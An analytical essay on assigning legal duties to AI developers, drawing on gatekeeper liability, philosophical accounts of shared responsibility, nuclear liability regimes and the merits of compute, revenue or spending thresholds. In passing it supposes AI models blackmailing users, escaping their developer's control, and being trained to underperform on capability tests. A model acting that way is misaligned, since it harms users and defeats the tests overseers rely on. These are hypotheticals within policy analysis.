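Gatekeeper duties are already common in the United States. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, finds that environmental, employment, consumer protection and discrimination law all require large companies to regulate third parties, and make them liable if they fail. Making a cloud company legally responsible for some of what its customers do would therefore not be a radical step.

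Cloud companies probably meet the first two conditions. Lawsuits do too little to deter a developer whose model could cause more damage than the firm is worth, and a cloud company earns money from each training run but usually loses nothing if the model later hurts strangers. Cloud companies would be less reliable as gatekeepers, because a developer that loses its account can go to another provider, possibly abroad, and some of the largest developers, such as Google, own their data centres and would have to restrain themselves.

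Cloud companies can also detect a very large training run much more easily than they can detect an unsafe model. Kraakman's conditions therefore support narrow duties for cloud companies, such as checking who their customers are, reporting very large training runs and suspending an account when officials order it. The conditions don't support making a cloud company guarantee the safety of its customers' models.

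Evaluators are much better at detecting dangerous capabilities, since that is their job. But an evaluator can't stop a release unless the law or a contract requires its approval, and a developer that dislikes its findings may hire a more lenient evaluator. Developers also pay the evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason not to report problems. The FRONTIER Act would partly deal with this by requiring very large developers to retain an independent verifier.

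The bill would also shield verifiers from most lawsuits, which removes much of the threat that gatekeeper liability relies on. Some protection is reasonable, because a small evaluator that faced liability for a $10 billion disaster might leave the business or refuse the riskiest clients, who most need an evaluator. But legislators could cap its liability at several times its fees, so that carelessness would still be expensive but evaluators could stay in business.

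### Assigning a task and sharing its cost

Philosophers have reached similar conclusions without starting from economic cost. In "Apportioning Responsibilities", Robert Goodin distinguishes blame from task responsibility, a concept similar to Hart's role-responsibility. Someone responsible for a task must see that a certain result comes about. She may delegate the work but must check that somebody does it.

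Goodin argued in "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988) that special duties are a way of carrying out general duties that everyone has. In his example, a hundred bathers who all swim out to save a drowning man will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard, even if other people on the beach could do the job equally well. If she fails to act, the general duty falls on the others again.

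A lifeguard's position helps explain why equals can have unequal duties. The comparison with firms is limited, however, because appointing a lifeguard makes it unnecessary for other bathers to jump in, while imposing a duty on one firm doesn't make another equally blameworthy firm's precautions unnecessary.

David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, thinks ability is only one of several grounds for giving someone the responsibility to put a bad situation right. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he lists six ways in which an agent can have a connection to people who need help:

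- It may be morally responsible for their condition, in the sense of deserving blame.
- It may have outcome responsibility, as when a shop fairly wins customers from a rival and so causes its decline.
- It may have caused the condition without even that degree of responsibility, for example in an unforeseeable accident.
- It may have benefited from what happened.
- It may have the capacity to help.
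- It may belong to the same community, such as a family or nation.

Miller has no formula for weighing these connections, so when they point to different agents, we have to judge which is strongest. He was writing mainly about people who already need help, but his list is also useful for preventing harm. A chip company might be connected to an AI risk through causation and benefit, and a developer through capacity and blame.

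In an earlier article, *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), Miller criticised relying on capacity alone. Capacity covers both how effectively someone can help and how great a burden helping would be, and these can diverge. The strongest swimmer on a beach, for example, may also be the most frightened of the sea. Relying on capacity alone also ignores how the need arose, so a careful person may repeatedly have to rescue a careless one. One solution is to separate immediate responsibility from final responsibility, so that the strong swimmer rescues the victim now and the person who pushed the victim off the pier pays for the damage later.

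On this view, a legislature could have a good reason to make A do some work but no good reason to make A pay for all of it. If A's $2 million test for biological weapons is equally useful to five developers, a levy of $400,000 on each would cover the cost. A would do the test because it is able to, and B would still pay its share.

### Iris Marion Young on leaving people out

A levy deals with cost, but a selective duty may also affect what the exempt parties believe about their own responsibility. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) raised this problem in discussing sweatshops, where people sew clothes for very low wages in dangerous conditions. The American retailer J.C. Penney, which had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, bought clothes from the Philippines through an importer. The importer dealt with an exporter, which hired a contractor that organised many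 smaller factories. A factory manager who abuses workers does wrong, but he may also be close to bankruptcy and under pressure from the firms above him. If campaigners shut his factory, two more may open elsewhere.

Young concluded that the usual "liability model", which looks for whoever caused a harm and blames them, is necessary but insufficient. She added a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can fulfill it only by acting together. A shopper who bought a shirt in good faith need not feel guilty, but she can't say that the factory's conditions have nothing to do with her.

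The liability model separates the people responsible from others, "who by implication are not responsible". A selective AI law could have the same effect. Once a statute names large developers, a hospital may stop checking its model's advice, and B may tell its customers that safety is a concern for bigger companies.

Giving one person a special duty, as in Goodin's lifeguard example, doesn't cancel everyone else's general duty, and the law can make this explicit. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their workers' safety as far as is reasonably practicable, but those with fewer than five employees don't have to write down a safety policy. An AI statute could likewise require every developer to take reasonable care but only some to publish frameworks.

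The reply shows that a selective law need not absolve anyone, but Young could still be right about how people react. She observes that people who feel blamed tend to get defensive and look for someone else to blame. This seems true, but she doesn't measure how often naming one party makes others careless. That would depend partly on how well the exempt parties understood their remaining duties.

Young's model gives firm A little support for demanding the same duties as firm B. She says that responsibility can vary in degree, especially with a party's power to influence the process. A longer version published the following year (Young 2006) adds privilege, interest and collective ability alongside power as grounds for deciding what each party should do. A powerful developer could therefore have more responsibility than a weak one, though the weak one would rarely have none.

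*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) argues that social connection, in Young's model, is a new ground for holding people responsible, not a new type of responsibility. It also objects that her model plays down the culpability of American voters for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes the responsibility she had in mind as political rather than moral or legal. If so, that responsibility gives B a reason to support better rules for the industry, but a legislature needs further arguments to turn this reason into a duty with penalties.

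### Nuclear accidents and the blameless operator

Nuclear law is hard to reconcile with the view that liability should follow blame. The Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly western European, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries worldwide, both make the plant's operator liable for a nuclear accident. Suppose a manufacturer carelessly supplies a cracked valve, the operator inspects it properly without finding the crack, and the valve fails. The victims can claim only from the operator. The operator can recover the money from the manufacturer only if their written contract says so. Otherwise, it can recover only from an individual who meant to cause the damage.

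Lawyers call this channelling. The operator's liability is also strict, so victims don't have to prove fault, and the operator must carry insurance or other financial security. In return, countries may limit the amount it has to pay.

Japan belonged to neither convention when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011, but its national law followed the same approach. The operator, Tepco, owed the compensation. In 2016 a Tokyo court rejected a claim by several thousand people against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors.

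The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has a similar result, though victims can still sue a negligent supplier. The operator's insurance covers anyone who is liable for the accident, so the supplier doesn't have to pay. Private insurance provides the first $500 million for each site. If that runs out, the operators of all the large American reactors contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps liability at that level. A company that has run its reactors perfectly may therefore have to pay for an accident at a competitor's plant.

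Governments had practical reasons for these rules. In the 1950s, a company with a small contract for pumps or valves could have faced claims large enough to ruin it, and many suppliers were unwilling to take part without protection. Insurance was also scarce. If ten companies involved in one plant each needed $500 million of cover, insurers would have had to promise $5 billion against a single accident that might cost $500 million. A single policy let them offer more cover for each plant. Victims also benefited, because they knew whom to claim from and didn't have to wait while the companies argued about who made the mistake.

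These reasons don't show that the operator is always the least-cost avoider, since the manufacturer could probably have found the cracked valve more cheaply. But the operator chooses its suppliers, inspects the equipment and controls the reactor every day, and it can demand better valves or a contractual right to recover its losses. So it may be the best party to organise precautions, even when others are better placed to take some of them.

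Governments can also make one firm responsible for compensation while leaving other firms with some legal duties. American regulations require suppliers of important reactor components to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. A manufacturer that finds such a defect after delivery must report it, even though the operator's insurance would pay for a resulting accident.

### India's exception and its repeal

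India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act 2010 departed from the international rule. Many Indians remembered the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people, and opposed letting foreign suppliers escape responsibility. Victims still claimed from the operator, but once the operator had paid, it could recover money from a supplier that had provided defective equipment or substandard services. Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025 Key Reforms and Liability Framework* explains that this right applied even if the contract didn't mention it.

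The Indian rule resembled Miller's separation of immediate from final responsibility. The operator paid promptly because it was easy to find and was required to be able to pay, while a supplier that had caused the accident could ultimately bear the loss. On fairness alone, the Indian rule seems better than the conventions.

But suppliers disliked the liability rule. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes their exposure as open-ended and calls it a key factor in foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter the Indian market. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* lists the rule as the second obstacle, after a 1962 law that allowed only government-owned companies to run nuclear plants. CSIS's *Back in Play* adds that renewable energy with storage is still cheaper than new nuclear power in most cases. It is therefore hard to say how many reactors the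 liability rule prevented.

Parliament replaced both laws with the SHANTI Act, which received the President's assent on 20 December 2025 (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). The Act ended the government's monopoly on nuclear generation. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if a written contract allows it or if someone specifically intended to cause nuclear damage. Mondaq's *SHANTI Act a Structural Reset of India's Nuclear Energy Framework* presents this as a return to international practice. CSIS describes supplier liability as "removed", which is slightly too strong because the exceptions for contracts and intent remain.

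The new law also removed the option of suing under general tort law and excluded the civil courts from nuclear damage claims, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), an Indian law firm that analysed the bill. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau said that a unified law would expand nuclear energy and encourage innovation while upholding high standards of safety and liability. The government evidently decided that a fairer final distribution of losses was not worth discouraging suppliers. That judgement about energy policy doesn't show that a negligent supplier deserves to escape liability.

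### Treating AI developers like nuclear operators

Several writers want AI liability to be modelled on nuclear liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers of frontier models bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. His definition might depend on the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or whether the event involved something like a biological weapon or critical infrastructure.

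Trout relies on research suggesting that developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders, and that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers know more about them than deployers do. He would make only developers liable, partly to reduce litigation and to let insurers commit more money to each one. The cap on their liability is less generous than it looks, because a company can't pay more than it has. A cap well above a developer's likely assets, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability without insurance. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would mainly lead developers to do less, without making them more careful.

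Compulsory insurance is supposed to prevent disasters as well as pay for them. Trout expects the companies that most underestimate the risk to be among the most successful, since they spend less on avoiding it. A large annual premium would make the risk hard to ignore. Insurers would also have reasons to inspect developers and study how accidents happen. He points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies regulate themselves. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and to the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

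In a later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues more explicitly that, because insurance also makes carelessness cheaper for the insured, it reduces harm only if insurers do enough to counteract that effect. For frontier AI, he recommends a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks and a specialised insurer covering a few major developers, ideally owned jointly by those developers. He works for a company in the AI insurance business, which he says did not fund the research.

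Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws on experience with cybersecurity insurance. Insurers have covered hacking for years without reliably making their customers more secure. A nuclear insurer can send engineers to inspect the same reactor every year, but AI models change every few months, and there is no long record of AI disasters to base premiums on.

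The nuclear analogy is also controversial. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics note that nuclear weapons have centralised control and clear physical constraints, and the paper replies that its comparison is with civilian power stations. That answers the point about weapons, but a civilian reactor also stays in one place under one operator, and people can usually agree that it has had an accident. The paper concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should require. Those disputes could bring back much of the litigation that channelling is meant to avoid.

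It is also unclear which AI firm corresponds to the operator of a nuclear reactor. Nuclear law makes the company that runs the reactor pay and protects the company that designed it. If a hospital runs an AI model on its own computers, the hospital looks like the operator and the developer like the supplier, so copying the nuclear rule would make the hospital liable. The analogy supports developer liability better when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can monitor or withdraw it. It is weakest when the developer has published the model's parameters, because it no longer controls the copies. The law could still make that developer pay, but the argument would have to rest on its decision to publish.

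Exclusive liability would also protect deployers and suppliers that behave badly. A power company that ignored a developer's warnings and let an AI agent control its whole network would owe nothing for the resulting catastrophe. The developer could refuse to sell to reckless customers or require them to indemnify it, but that is difficult with thousands of customers. A better rule might make the developer compensate victims first and then let it recover money from a grossly negligent deployer. Reactor makers stayed out of India's market in response to a similar right, which is a reason to keep this one narrow. Hospitals and power companies might not leave the AI market in the same way, though, because they have other reasons to use AI.

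### Whether this ground punishes competence

A covered firm may complain that duties based on ability punish it for being good at its job. Suppose firm A spent years building an excellent safety team while firm B spent the same money on advertising. If the law then gives A more work because A can do it more cheaply, A seems to be making up for B's neglect. This is Miller's worry that assigning duties by capacity ignores how people came to have that capacity.

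"Punishes" is too strong a word, since a duty to act doesn't condemn anyone, but the duty does impose a cost, which can change what firms do. Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, argues that the usual negligence test encourages parties to invest in prevention in order to shift liability to others. In the example with 500 deployers, a developer facing a $2 million duty could spend $1 million on a filter that reduces each deployer's cost from $50,000 to $3,000. The deployers could then prevent the loss for $1.5 million, so a court that looks only at the remaining costs would give them the duty. The developer would save $1 million, but prevention would cost $2.5 million in total instead of $2 million.

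Legislators can reduce this problem by fixing the duty before the developer chooses its precautions, and by basing it on something that a firm can't easily avoid. Control over a model is a better basis than safety expertise, because a firm could escape a duty based on expertise by sacking its experts. A developer that trains a model and decides whether to release it has control over it even if it employs nobody who understands biological weapons.

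A duty that depends on control doesn't single out A for its competence. Suppose a precaution would cost A $2 million and B $6 million, because B's engineers are less experienced, and would prevent $10 million of expected loss from each firm's model. The precaution is worth taking at both firms. A law that bound only A would give B an advantage for being bad at safety, which is the unfairness A is complaining about. Extending the duty to B would remove that advantage.

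If the precaution would cost B $12 million, it is no longer worth taking. But B can also decide not to release the model. If the release is worth $4 million to B and its customers, cancelling it would give up that value but prevent $10 million of expected loss. B's lack of skill would then be a reason to excuse it from taking the precaution, but not to let it release the model without the precaution.

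## Computing power, revenue and spending as measures of danger

An exemption for B is easiest to defend if a duty would prevent much less harm at B than at A. Legislators can't measure this directly for every developer, so they use a proxy, an easily measured trait that they hope goes along with danger. Many laws use proxies, such as the voting age. A girl of seventeen may have better judgement than her uncle, but in most countries only he can vote, because nobody wants officials to examine each voter's judgement. A proxy for dangerous AI also has to work before a model is trained, when developers need to know whether they will have duties but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

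### Two kinds of error

Suppose eight of 100 developers have dangerous models. A law covers the ten developers that used the most training compute, and six of those ten have dangerous models.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Exempt | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The law is underinclusive because it misses two of the eight dangerous developers, or 25 per cent. It is also overinclusive because it burdens four harmless ones. Those four are about 4 per cent of all harmless developers but 40 per cent of the developers the law covers, so its defenders can accurately cite the lower figure and its critics the higher one.

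The six dangerous developers that the law covers can object that it misses two other dangerous ones, as A objects about B. The four harmless developers it covers have the simpler complaint that they shouldn't have the duty at all.

Legislators could lower the threshold to catch the two dangerous developers that it misses, with results like these:

| Developers covered | Dangerous ones covered | Dangerous ones missed | Harmless ones covered |
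|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 25 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| 60 | 8 | 0 | 52 |

Whether a duty should extend to more firms depends on what it costs. Suppose that covering a dangerous developer prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, and that extending the duty from 10 firms to 25 would cover one more such developer, as would extending it from 25 to 60. If the duty costs each firm $1 million a year, the first extension costs $15 million and is worthwhile, but the second costs $35 million and is not. If the duty costs $2 million per firm, the law should stay at 10 firms, and if it costs $500,000, the law should cover all 60. A cheap duty, such as publishing a safety framework, should therefore cover many more developers than an expensive one, such as retaining an outside verifier.

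Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A better proxy could reduce both, for instance by picking out ten developers, eight of them dangerous. The most important property of compute, revenue or spending as a proxy is therefore how well it ranks developers by danger, wherever the threshold is set.

### Training compute

A bigger training run usually produces a more capable model, and a developer can calculate the run's size in advance. But nobody derived the threshold of 10^26 operations from evidence about danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that no research had shown models above that threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models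 after GPT-4.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when it answers a question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did better on many tasks when it reasoned for longer. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Other leading developers soon copied the method. A criminal may therefore be able to get better help from the same model by paying for more computation, which adds nothing to the training total.

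Developers can also run many small models as one system. If each model took 10^24 operations to train, each is far below the American threshold, no matter how capable a hundred of them are together.

Compute becomes a weaker proxy for danger as training grows more efficient. Suppose that every year better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability. A dangerous model that took 2 × 10^26 operations when legislators wrote the law would take only 2.5 × 10^25 three years later, well below a threshold of 10^26. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more firms can afford to pass 10^26 for ordinary purposes. A fixed threshold can therefore become both more underinclusive and more overinclusive.

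Something similar happened to an early proposal based on the number of parameters. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI suggested requiring government approval for any model with more than one billion parameters. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) noted that people were widely using open-source models with up to 670 billion.

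#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Appenzeller and Perault call this the most common way to train a small language model. Their example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made from a model that Meta had published. DeepSeek had one of its own large models write out its reasoning on many problems, selected about a million examples and trained Meta's model on them.

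Meta's model had 70 billion parameters. The last step took about 2 × 10^21 operations, or roughly one fifty-thousandth of the American threshold, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token and assuming 5,000 tokens per example. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that this step cost less than $1,000, though the research that produced the examples very likely cost millions.

It is hard to say whether a student model's compute total should include the compute used to train its teacher. Including it could make a startup a frontier developer for spending $1,000 on distilling a frontier model, but excluding it could leave the developer exempt even if the student acquired a dangerous skill. Neither rule suits every case, because a student may learn from its teacher how to solve equations without learning anything about viruses. A rule based on the skills the student acquired would be more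 accurate, but it would be a capability test rather than a compute threshold.

The teacher's developer may be able to do something about this. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of legislative proposals from June, Anthropic (2026) recommends that covered developers watch for unauthorised distillation of their models, and that governments create channels for reporting it. Covered firms would then partly act as gatekeepers for exempt ones. That wouldn't help when the developer has published the teacher model and lets anyone distil it.

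#### What counts as training

Ball and Ramakrishnan give other reasons the total is hard to define. Training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier point, so it isn't obvious whether the repeated work should count twice. Developers also use existing models to generate training data, which takes computation. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computation it does for customers might count as training. A developer might also use a covered model to help design a more efficient one, which would then stay below the threshold because of the old model's work.

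How a law defines training compute matters more than it used to. Developers once spent about 99 per cent of training compute on the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. By 2025 industry observers estimated that later refinement took 10 to 20 per cent. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will define training compute differently, so that the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another, even if both set the same number.

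They also concede that nobody has found a better proxy among the measurable properties of models. Compute works well for excluding developers that could not train a frontier model from scratch, which is nearly all of them, but much less well for identifying developers that can get a dangerous capability from somebody else's model.

### Revenue and spending

Appenzeller and Perault want to spare "Little Tech", their name for startups. They argue that revenue is the best measure for doing so, because a startup may have to spend heavily on training to compete with large companies, and because training costs are hard to assign. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that cost another developer $40 million, the result could count as a $10 million model or a $50 million one. They also estimate that as much as 90 per cent of the true cost comes before the final training run, so a developer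 that spent $100 million in total might have spent only $10 million on the final run. Revenue avoids these problems, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

This is a good argument that revenue measures ability to pay, but not that it measures danger. The post argues that people who set compute and cost thresholds mistake "math and money" for the harms that regulation should prevent, but that objection applies to revenue too. It also says a Texas proposal for a $100 billion threshold would probably separate startups from larger companies. That threshold is 200 times California's, and a firm well below it could build very dangerous models.

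Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has a financial interest in exempting them, which is a reason to check its argument carefully. The points about assigning costs seem right regardless of that interest, but it may help explain why the firm says so much about the burden on startups and so little about what a startup's model could do.

Companies with more revenue may be more dangerous, because revenue pays for chips and researchers, and a company with large sales probably has many users, so a single flaw can hurt more people. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models". This is plausible for small companies in general, but SB 53's revenue test matters only for developers that have trained or begun training a frontier model. A startup in that group is already an exception to the generalisation.

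Revenue also tends to arrive late. A developer could spend three years and $9 billion of its investors' money on a model that it uses only for its own research. The developer would have no sales, but the model could still escape its control, or an employee could steal it. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would include a revenue threshold in its definition of "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Depending on how the final text measured revenue, such a developer might have no duties under the act.

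California's revenue threshold came partly from political bargaining. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's supporters met opponents' concerns by raising the threshold for large developers and dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The threshold may still be reasonable, since a legislature may care about what firms can afford, but it isn't evidence that developers become dangerous at $500 million in revenue.

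Spending on research is a better measure of what a developer is trying to build, because it also covers firms that have not yet sold anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research and development spending above $1 billion.

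These tests give different results for four invented developers:

| Developer | SB 53's upper tier | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: 3 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion on research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product: 2 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $3 billion on research | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
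| Profitable mid-sized firm: 4 × 10^25 operations, $800 million revenue, $400 million on research | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Small firm distilling the leader's model: 5 × 10^24 operations, $20 million revenue, $30 million on research | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The FRONTIER Act requires a firm to meet both tests rather than either one, so the laboratory with no product would stay in its lowest tier. Requiring both burdens fewer harmless firms but also misses more of the dangerous ones. None of the tests covers the small firm at the bottom, which is a serious mistake unless its model learned only harmless skills.

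### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose the spending test as part of a larger plan, in which lawmakers would regulate large AI developers as companies and rely less on rules about particular models or uses. They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. The United States approves drugs one at a time, because a drug doesn't usually change after it ships. Banks have duties as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

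They argue that some dangers have little to do with any model's features. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent these things.

Other dangers come from combining models. Suppose a developer's best model can carry out long projects but contains no secret information about biological weapons, while an older, weaker model contains some. Each might pass its own safety test, but the two could be dangerous together. Inspectors who looked only at the stronger model would miss this danger.

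Company-wide duties also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a developer to report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and to report separately before any decision that seriously increased the risk, whatever the developer called that decision.

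They reject relying mainly on rules about uses, partly because users can't detect a danger that entered the model during training. A rule for users does little to help if the danger is that the model will blackmail them. Such rules can also apply very broadly. A 2025 Texas bill would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. They think it could have covered a small business posting a job advert on social media.

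These are good arguments for company-wide duties, but most don't show that spending should decide which companies have those duties. A law could apply to any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations and regulate its security, staff vetting and smaller models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this hybrid would bring many of the same benefits and might be a sensible intermediate step. Their case for a spending trigger therefore depends on their other claim, that spending is easier to measure than compute and will stay a good proxy for longer.

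That claim is plausible, but spending is also a flawed measure. A developer that wastes $1.2 billion on failed experiments would be covered, while one that reached the same capability for $300 million would not. Officials would also have to decide which salaries, chips and data centres count as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries, but they note that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. With so few firms at the frontier, a sudden increase in subsidiaries would be easy to notice.

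They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier. If many firms can build a model that helps make biological weapons, regulating the biggest spenders won't be enough. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may use or possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without cooperation between countries. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Anthropic devotes half its framework to similar measures against biological and cyber attacks. Such measures protect people equally from A's model and B's, without needing a threshold.

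How urgently the law needs to cover exempt developers depends on how far they are behind the leaders. If they take five years to match the leaders' capabilities, officials have time to study the danger and extend the law. If they take six months, requiring only the leaders to install safeguards protects the public for about six months.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to find out what the risks are. Suppose that firm A's models reach each new capability a year before firm B's. Officials can learn what is coming from tests on A's models, but they learn much less from the same tests on B's models a year later. This is a relevant reason to impose a duty to test and report on A alone, even if B's models eventually become just as dangerous. It doesn't justify exempting B from protecting its models against theft, because a thief can do as much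 damage with B's model as with A's.

The argument also assumes that the biggest spenders encounter every important danger first. In 2024, Newsom worried about small, specialised models. A company that spends $20 million on a model for designing viruses might discover a danger that a general-purpose developer has not.

### Correcting a crude threshold

#### Exceptions for individual models

A provider above the EU's compute threshold can argue for an exemption, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. In the example with 100 developers, suppose two of the four harmless covered firms win exemptions and officials designate one of the two dangerous firms that the threshold missed. The law would then cover seven dangerous firms and two harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to cover the same seven would also cover 18 harmless firms.

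The improvement depends on good information. Putting the burden of persuasion on the provider makes sense because it has the test results, but it also has a reason to present them selectively. If a dangerous developer wins an exemption, the procedure has made things worse. Under designation, by contrast, officials have to find out about a dangerous model from a developer that may not have to tell them much.

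#### Tiers and periodic revision

Tiers let legislators set a low threshold for cheap duties and a high one for expensive duties, which fits the weighing of costs against expected harm. But tiers don't make the proxy more accurate, so if revenue is a poor guide to danger, three revenue tiers will still sort developers poorly.

Revising a threshold keeps it from becoming obsolete. Anthropic recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator can keep up with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that even an up-to-date compute threshold becomes a worse proxy if progress comes from sources other than compute. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

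Officials also need to be able to both raise and lower the threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would only let them raise it, so they could release harmless firms as computing became cheaper but could not cover a dangerous firm that had become more efficient.

#### Capability tests

The most direct solution is to test what a model can do. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense eventually, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more cautious, because experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to detect them, and some dangers may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also fear that if a developer takes on expensive duties only when it discovers that its model is dangerous, it will have a reason not to look for dangers.

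Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by using a proxy to decide which firms must be tested and the test results to decide which have further duties. Suppose that a law required the 25 developers with the most training compute to let an outside body run a short test, and that the test flagged six of the seven dangerous firms and two of the 18 harmless ones. Those eight firms would then have the expensive duties. The original threshold also caught six dangerous firms, but it caught four harmless ones. A developer could not escape the duties by refusing to look for dangers in its model, though it might still train the model to do badly on the test. The extra accuracy would be worthwhile only if testing 25 firms cost less than imposing the duties on two more harmless ones.

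### The dispute over Anthropic's 10^25 line

On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential text of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The bill was based on Anthropic's June framework. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser a year earlier, objected on X that the bill's compute threshold was too low.

Sacks began his post by asking whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. 24/7 Wall St. reproduced the post the next day in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

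In October 2025, Sacks had made the broader accusation that Anthropic was using fear to shape regulation in its own interest and was harming startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, defended simple rules with thresholds that protected startups. Both men had interests at stake, since Anthropic competes with some of the firms that the rules would bind, and venture capitalists like Sacks invest in others.

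Whether Sacks is right about startups depends on whether the bill has a financial test as well as a compute threshold, as the June framework does. A startup that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earned $50 million and spent $200 million on research would be exempt under that framework. If the bill used only the compute threshold, it would cover this startup, and more startups as computing became cheaper.

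Public descriptions suggest that the bill follows the framework closely, but they don't establish whether it includes the revenue and spending test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the test as part of the framework but doesn't say whether the bill repeats it.

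If the bill includes the financial test, choosing a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26 mainly adds rich firms that train somewhat smaller models, like the mid-sized firm in the table. Few people would call such a firm a startup, but it might still be harmless. In that case, the lower threshold would cost the firm money without protecting anyone.

Sacks's question about the frontier is also different from the question of danger. If the leading models use far more than 10^25 operations, a model at that level is no longer at the frontier, but it is no safer than before. If it could help a terrorist make a virus in 2026, it could still do so in 2029 unless defences had improved. A threshold that rises with the frontier suits a law meant to discover new dangers, while a law meant to control known dangers needs a threshold that stays where those dangers begin.

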